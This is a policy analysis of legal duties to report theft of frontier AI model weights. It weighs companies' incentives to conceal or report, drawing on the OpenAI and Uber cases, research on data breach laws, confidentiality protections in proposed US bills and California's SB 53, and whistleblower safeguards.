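A regulator can respond to a theft only if somebody reports it, and often nobody outside the company will know about it. Reporting can bring lawsuits, lost customers and questions from officials. A legal duty penalizes silence, but it may also make reporting riskier, leading a company to hide a theft it would otherwise have privately told the FBI about. The duty could also change how much developers spend on security, and perhaps whether anyone tries to steal a model.

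### What a thief has to fear

A duty to report makes police more likely to hear about a theft while they can still investigate it. The risk of investigation should worry employees in the United States most, because police can search their homes and they could lose their careers, though Linwei Ding's sentence of under a year may reassure some of them. A foreign intelligence officer will probably never stand trial, and the officer's government may be willing to accept some sanctions in exchange for a frontier model.

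Warnings could discourage a state more than punishment does. An intelligence service may spend months finding an unknown flaw in widely used software, hoping to use it against many targets. If one developer's report leads to a warning within a day, the other targets can fix the flaw, and the service has used up a valuable tool on a single model. But this requires the developer to notice the break-in and officials to send the warning, so it deters the stealthiest spies least.

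Some criminals have used disclosure rules against their victims. In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have broken into, had not disclosed the attack. The SEC's four-day disclosure deadline had not yet taken effect. Someone who stole model weights could similarly threaten to report a developer that had kept the theft quiet. A developer that had already reported the theft would have much less to fear from such a threat.

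### When it pays to hide a theft

Suppose a company has found a theft and cares only about money. Let C be what a report would cost it, B what the government's help would be worth, D what it would lose if it hid the theft and somebody exposed it, and p the chance of exposure. Reporting costs C − B, and hiding costs p × D on average. The company therefore reports when

p > (C − B) ÷ D

In this invented example, publicly reporting a theft costs the company $500 million, mostly in lost customers and lawsuits, and the government's help in removing the intruder is worth $50 million. If the company hides the theft and someone exposes it, the company loses the same $500 million, another $200 million because of the cover-up, and a $1 million fine.

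| Rule | C | B | D | Company reports if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports, fine of 1 | 500 | 50 | 701 | 64% |
| Public reports, fine of 300 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Confidential reports, fine of 1 | 100 | 50 | 701 | 7% |

A $1 million fine hardly affects the decision, but a $300 million fine, which a company would reach under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties after hiding a theft for 300 days, affects it noticeably. Keeping reports confidential makes a much bigger difference in this example. If reports were public, the fine would have to be about $5.6 billion to lower the threshold to 7 percent.

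The example favours confidentiality because it assumes that most of the harm a company suffers from reporting comes from publicity. Confidentiality would help less if the company were more worried about regulators than customers. It would also do little for a listed company, which usually must disclose a material theft in a public SEC filing anyway.

Confidentiality weakens the company's reason to prevent thefts. Suppose a hidden theft has a 20 percent chance of being exposed. If reports are public, the company hides the theft and loses 20 percent of $701 million, or about $140 million, on average. If reports are confidential, it reports the theft and loses only $50 million. Now suppose better security would cut the chance of a theft from 10 percent a year to 5 percent. Not counting losses from the theft itself, the improvement saves the company about $7 million a year under public reporting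 but only $2.5 million under confidential reporting. A law that lowers the cost of reporting should therefore set security requirements separately, because fear of embarrassment will give companies less reason to prevent thefts.

### Leaks, careers and delay

The formula treats a company as one person making one decision, but dozens of people may know about a theft. Any of them could tell a journalist, and the company cannot reliably estimate the chance that they will. The thief may also reveal the theft by posting the model online or trying to sell it.

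Managers' interests can also differ from the company's. A security chief who could be prosecuted for hiding a theft may insist on reporting it even when the company would benefit from concealment. Another might hide it because the report would reveal mistakes that could end their career. Managers may also prefer concealment because a report has immediate consequences, while exposure may come years later, after they have left or sold their shares.

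Many people would also report a theft because they think it is right, particularly at companies whose staff worry about what their models can do. However, the formula leaves out any harm the stolen model does to strangers, because the company does not pay for it.

### Silence at OpenAI and a cover-up at Uber

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The public learned of it in July 2024 from the New York Times, which reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the board, and staff at a meeting in April 2023, but decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties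 to a foreign government.

No one has identified a reporting law that OpenAI broke, and the company did not really cover up the hack, since it told its whole staff. But it decided not to call the FBI based on a guess about who the hacker was, and the Senate's 2014 inquiry showed that military contractors were bad at making the same kind of guess. Even the FRONTIER Act would probably not have required a report, since the hacker never reached any weights. The case also suggests that large groups can keep secrets longer than one might expect, since about 15 months passed between the staff meeting and the newspaper report.

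In 2016, Uber deliberately concealed a data breach from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was already investigating an earlier one. Two hackers told the company that November that they had copied data on its users, which turned out to cover 57 million riders and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the FTC ten days before he learned of this. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who find security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. According to prosecutors, the hackers went on to break into other technology companies.

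New management disclosed the breach a year later, and Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him $50,000, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

The pending investigation gave Uber more reason to hide a second breach, because disclosing it would have undermined what the company had just told the commission. Regulators who punish one incident harshly may therefore hear less about the next. Prosecutors could convict Sullivan largely because of the same investigation, since he had misled officials who were already asking questions. He had also taken active steps to hide a crime. A manager who said nothing about stolen weights when no investigation was under way would be much harder to prosecute.

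Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a named executive to certify each year that the company has reported every theft it knows of, with personal penalties for lying. Executives would then insist on seeing the evidence, but some would report trivial events to protect themselves, and good candidates might avoid the job.

### The incentive not to look

A company can avoid the choice between reporting and hiding a theft by never finding out about it. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, and the reporting duties in both federal bills depend on some knowledge of one. A developer that keeps few logs and ignores its alerts may never learn of a theft. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) similarly says that organizations with weak security may be unable to tell that a breach has happened.

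Even a company that intends to obey the law may decide to look less carefully. The value of extra monitoring is

yearly value = chance of theft × (benefit of finding it − net cost of reporting it) − cost of monitoring

Suppose monitoring costs $5 million a year, and there is a 2 percent chance each year of a theft that only this monitoring would reveal. Finding the theft lets the company remove the intruder before the intruder steals its next model, which is worth $400 million. With no duty to report, the monitoring is worth 0.02 × 400 − 5, or $3 million a year, so the company buys it. If the company must report each theft it finds publicly, at a net cost of $450 million per report, the monitoring loses it $6 million a year. If the reports are confidential, at a net cost of $50 million each, the monitoring is worth $2 million a year, so the company buys it.

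Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only what an assessment uncovers, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do them badly or skip them. They also note that companies attract more scrutiny by disclosing incidents voluntarily than by staying silent.

The most direct remedy is to require every frontier developer to keep secure logs of access to its weights and of outgoing traffic. The logs take up little space compared with what developers already store, but staff have to examine them, and some employees will dislike being monitored. An intruder who reads the logs can also learn where the weights are and who can reach them.

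Audits can check that a developer keeps its logs and reads them. They cost money, take engineers' time, and require access to some of the company's most sensitive systems, which gives spies more people to recruit. Auditors may also miss a theft. If an audit finds half of hidden thefts, auditing every developer once a year gives a hidden theft a 50 percent chance of exposure. In the earlier example, that chance is too low to make a company file public reports when the fine is $1 million, but high enough when the fine is $300 million. With confidential reports, auditing about one developer in seven each year would be enough.

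A third remedy is to start the clock when the developer should have known about the theft. US health privacy rules already treat a breach as discovered on the day an organization knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". But in hindsight, an odd log entry from months earlier can seem like an obvious sign of theft, so a company could be penalized for failing to detect a highly skilled spy. Other companies might respond by reporting every oddity.

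The fairest version of the law would combine these remedies. It would list the records a developer must keep and the alerts it must investigate, and treat the developer as knowing whatever a competent check of them would have shown. A missed theft would count against the company if it had switched off the logging that would have revealed the theft, but not if the theft left no trace in the required records.

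### Evidence from data breach laws

All US states require companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. Most of the evidence on whether compulsory reporting works comes from two decades of research on these laws. That evidence is limited, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws are effective "far from settled".

The best-known estimate, from *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), is that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The paper uses complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, when 45 states adopted such laws at different times. It compares changes in identity theft in states with a law to changes in states that had not yet adopted one, adjusting for income, unemployment, population and other types of fraud.

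The estimate changed as the research progressed. According to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, an early draft covering 2002 to 2007 found a reduction of about 2 percent. A later working version, with data to 2009, gave 5.7 percent. The data are also imperfect because they consist of complaints from victims, many of whom do not know how a criminal got their details.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest that the laws might work in two ways. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices. The study measures the combined result, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Only the effect on companies would apply to a confidential report about model weights, though a warning to hospitals or banks might serve the same purpose as the notice to consumers. The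 study provides very little evidence about theft by a state. A criminal who steals card numbers has to use or sell them, which creates victims who complain, but a spy may use a stolen model for years without anyone complaining to the FTC.

Romanosky and colleagues chose not to count breaches, because a disclosure law makes companies reveal breaches they would previously have concealed, so the recorded number rises even if the true number falls. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019), which used breaches from 2005 to 2016 to study how companies responded to different notification laws, calls for caution for a similar reason. It found that policies that make a breach more costly reduced a company's later breaches by up to 50 percent, depending on the policy. That could mean that companies improved their security after a costly breach, but some may have learned to conceal the next one, which would produce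 the same drop in the records. Concealment is a more serious worry for theft by a state, which outsiders are less likely to notice.

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) provides more direct evidence that companies hide attacks. It compares attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6 percent in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, but by 0.7 percent after a disclosed one. The researchers concluded that managers probably withhold the more serious attacks, and estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that it happened.

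If we use these price falls as the formula's costs and assume the two groups of attacks were equally serious, C is 0.7 and D is 3.6. A manager who cared only about the share price should then disclose an attack whenever the chance of exposure was above 19 percent. But the groups probably differed in seriousness, so some of the larger fall may reflect worse attacks rather than a penalty for hiding them. The study can also include only withheld attacks that somebody eventually exposed. Attacks by a skilled state are more likely to stay hidden, so concealment may be a worse problem for model weights than these results suggest.

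A related study by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their company's shares before an attack became public if state law clearly required them to report the attack than if disclosure was left to their judgment. This supports a specific reporting trigger, such as any unauthorized copying of weights, over a vague one. The same should hold whether the thief is a criminal or a state, provided the company knows about the theft.

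Very few companies report breaches. *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, a study from Delft University of Technology, found that fewer than 0.05 percent of US companies had notified a breach in eight years, while 88 percent of the British companies in one survey said they had suffered data theft in 2009. The comparison is rough, because it mixes two countries and the American records were incomplete. The study also found that enforced sanctions make companies more likely to comply, and that fear for their reputation is a major reason they don't. This matches the formula, in which both the fine and the harm from publicity affect the decision to report.

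In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari argues that scholars have wrongly treated these laws as if they all did the same thing. Some require reports to a regulator and others only to consumers, and they differ in who can sue and how likely harm must be before a company has to report. The study uses identity theft reports since 2000 and a newer statistical method that compares each state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of other states. The differences between the laws matter for AI because a duty to tell a regulator in confidence resembles only some of the laws that earlier studies averaged together.

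### A model of reporting to authorities

The closest theoretical work is by Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*. In their model, two companies decide how much to spend on security and whether to report breaches to an authority, which uses the reports to help the other company. Reporting costs a company money, and the authority's advice benefits only its neighbour. Auditors visit at random and fine companies for any breach they failed to report. A company reports only if the chance of an audit is at least

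disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + fine)

This is the earlier formula with no government help for the reporting company, and with a loss on exposure equal to the disclosure cost plus the fine. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the chance of an audit has to be 50 percent. Laube and Böhme note that Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering all of them would need over 40,000 audits. Their practical objection about the number of audits is much weaker for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could audit all of them each year.

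In the model, only auditors can expose a hidden breach, so without audits no fine is large enough to make reporting worthwhile. This is too pessimistic, because news of a real breach can also leak, but a law that relied on fines alone would depend on such leaks for enforcement. The model's auditors also cannot tell whether a company hid a breach or never noticed it, so larger fines punish honest companies whose security tools failed. In cases of weight theft, records of which alerts the staff opened could help an auditor tell the difference.

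Laube and Böhme conclude that compulsory reporting is most likely to benefit society when:

- reporting is cheap
- an attack on one company endangers others
- companies detect most breaches
- the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice

AI developers plausibly meet the second condition, since they use much of the same software and the same spies want all their models. The third condition is doubtful when the thief is a state. The model's examples assume that companies miss 20 percent of breaches, but they might miss a far larger share of those by a leading intelligence service. The model also takes the attacker's behaviour as given, so it cannot show whether reporting would deter a state from attempting theft.

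*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, a second paper by Laube and Böhme, divides security spending into preventing breaches and detecting them. It suggests that companies with a duty to report spend more on detection and less on prevention than would be best for society, although the way authorities enforce the duty can shift spending back towards prevention. This seems to contradict the worry that companies will stop looking for breaches, but the model assumes that audits find every unreported breach, so a company that fails to look is still penalised. Companies have a reason to look if they expect someone else to find the breaches they miss.

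Too little prevention would be especially bad for model weights, because detecting a completed theft does not undo it. That is another reason for a law to require particular defences rather than leave all security spending to the incentives that reporting creates.

### Protecting companies that report

The U.S. House's June text of the AI Incident Reporting Act would protect developers much more than the Pentagon's rule that a report is not by itself evidence of poor security. Nobody could use a report, or anything the developer created solely to prepare it, against that developer in any civil, criminal or administrative case, or force the developer to hand over either as evidence. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. These limits would still apply after Commerce shared the report with another agency,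 and a company would not lose its trade secret protection or legal privilege by filing.

There are three exceptions. Officials could use a report to respond to or prevent a danger to the public, and to enforce the reporting duty itself. A company could still be liable for the incident if someone proved the case with evidence obtained independently of the report. For example, a developer's original access logs should remain available to a court because the developer did not create them for the report.

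Officials and developers could disagree about whether an order prevents a danger or regulates the developer. Suppose a report reveals that a company keeps copies of its best model on researchers' laptops. Commerce could say that ordering the company to move them would prevent another theft, and the company could reply that the order was regulation based on its own report. Congress should state plainly that officials can order urgent security fixes, even if they cannot fine the company for needing them.

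California's SB 53 exempts reports from the state's public records law, but it contains no general ban on using a report against the company. Officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The attorney general, who can sue developers, is one of those officials.

Aviation offers more conditional protection. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration waives fines and licence suspensions if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the person filed within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The agency can still record the violation.

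NASA's system covers individuals and near misses, so it would suit an engineer who left a copy of the weights on an exposed server and noticed the next morning. It fits a completed theft less well, because a theft is more like a crash, which an airline has to report and for which the system gives no immunity. An AI law could give a developer full protection for a near miss it reports promptly, and a reduced penalty for poor security if it promptly reports a theft. It would also help if reports went to an agency other than the regulator, as they do in aviation. Pilots may be more candid with NASA because it does not license them.

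### Protecting employees who speak up

Whistleblower protection makes hiding a theft riskier for a company. Suppose ten people know about a hidden theft, and each of them independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that someone will have spoken up within three years is

1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 60%

That is slightly below the 64 percent at which the company in the first row of the table would report. If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 6 percent, the total would rise to 84 percent, and the company would do better to report. It could respond by telling fewer people. If only three people knew, the chance would fall to 43 percent, but they would struggle to investigate a serious intrusion, and the secrecy would look very bad in court.

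California already protects some employees who report problems at frontier AI developers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law's rules for frontier developers. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

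An employee who revealed a hidden weight theft might have to work out which of these grounds applies. A theft that has injured nobody is not reportable in California, so hiding it does not violate the reporting rule. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must cover the security of unreleased weights. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the thief got in because the company ignored its framework, or if the company misled the public about the danger, the employee should be protected. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers how a developer stores its models, which gives the employee another argument for protection.

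SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who noticed a strange transfer might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law would protect other employees who reported a violation of SB 53, but they would have to know that a violation had occurred.

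Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act protects whistleblowers, although an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act from the same sponsors did. Employees could use the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel to report a theft, but nothing in the bill would stop their employer from firing them for it. This is a serious omission in bills that depend on companies reporting their own failures, and it is fairly easy to fix. The main drawback of adding protection is that some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and a public accusation could reveal a weakness before the company has fixed it. Sending complaints to an official in confidence, as California's law encourages, reduces that risk.

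### Does protection excuse negligence?

One objection to limiting the use of reports is that a company could leave its weights almost unguarded and, if they were stolen, escape punishment by reporting the theft. People harmed by the stolen model might also find it harder to win compensation. A hospital that sued over such harm, for example, could not demand the developer's report and might never learn of the theft.

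Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a negligent company would still face some risk, because others could use evidence from outside the report against it. That risk may be smaller in practice, because once officials have read a confidential report, the company's lawyers will argue that everything the officials found afterwards came from it. Investigators would need to keep a separate record of how they obtained each piece of evidence, and a small agency might decide the case was not worth the trouble.

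A narrower protection would answer much of the objection. It could apply only to prompt, complete and truthful reports, and exclude deliberate violations and repeated failures to fix a known weakness. Regulators could still enforce security standards through audits they would have done anyway, so a careless company might be penalized for what an auditor found even if nobody could use its report against it. To help people harmed by a stolen model, the law could end confidentiality for basic facts, such as the date of the theft and the model involved, after a fixed period, perhaps two years.

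Under this compromise, a company would be more reluctant to file a report because it would expect the report to become public in two years. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how many thefts companies would otherwise hide, which nobody knows. For weight theft, it seems better to err towards protecting reports, because other developers can use an early warning immediately, while a penalty for poor security is almost as useful if it comes later through an audit.

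### Keeping the reports safe

Spies would want to read a collection of theft reports, because it would describe how intruders got into the world's leading AI companies, what they took and which weaknesses remained. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system holding security plans and assessments of weaknesses that American chemical plants had submitted under federal rules. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files but could not rule it out, and had to warn the plants.

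Poor security for the reports themselves would also discourage reporting. In the earlier example, confidentiality cut the cost of a report from $500 million to $100 million. If the company thought its report had a 25 percent chance of leaking, the expected cost would rise to $200 million, and the company would report only if the chance of exposure was above 21 percent, rather than 7 percent.

The regulator can reduce the danger by leaving detailed evidence with the developer until an official needs it. Officials can hold any sensitive details they collect on a classified or isolated network, record who opens each report, and delete technical details once the developer has fixed the flaw. These measures slow sharing, so officials should write their warnings to other developers as separate documents.

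A law could also apply the same rule to the government. If an intruder gained access to the regulator's files, the regulator would have to tell every affected developer within 72 hours of reasonably believing the breach had happened, so that the developers could change any defences the files described.
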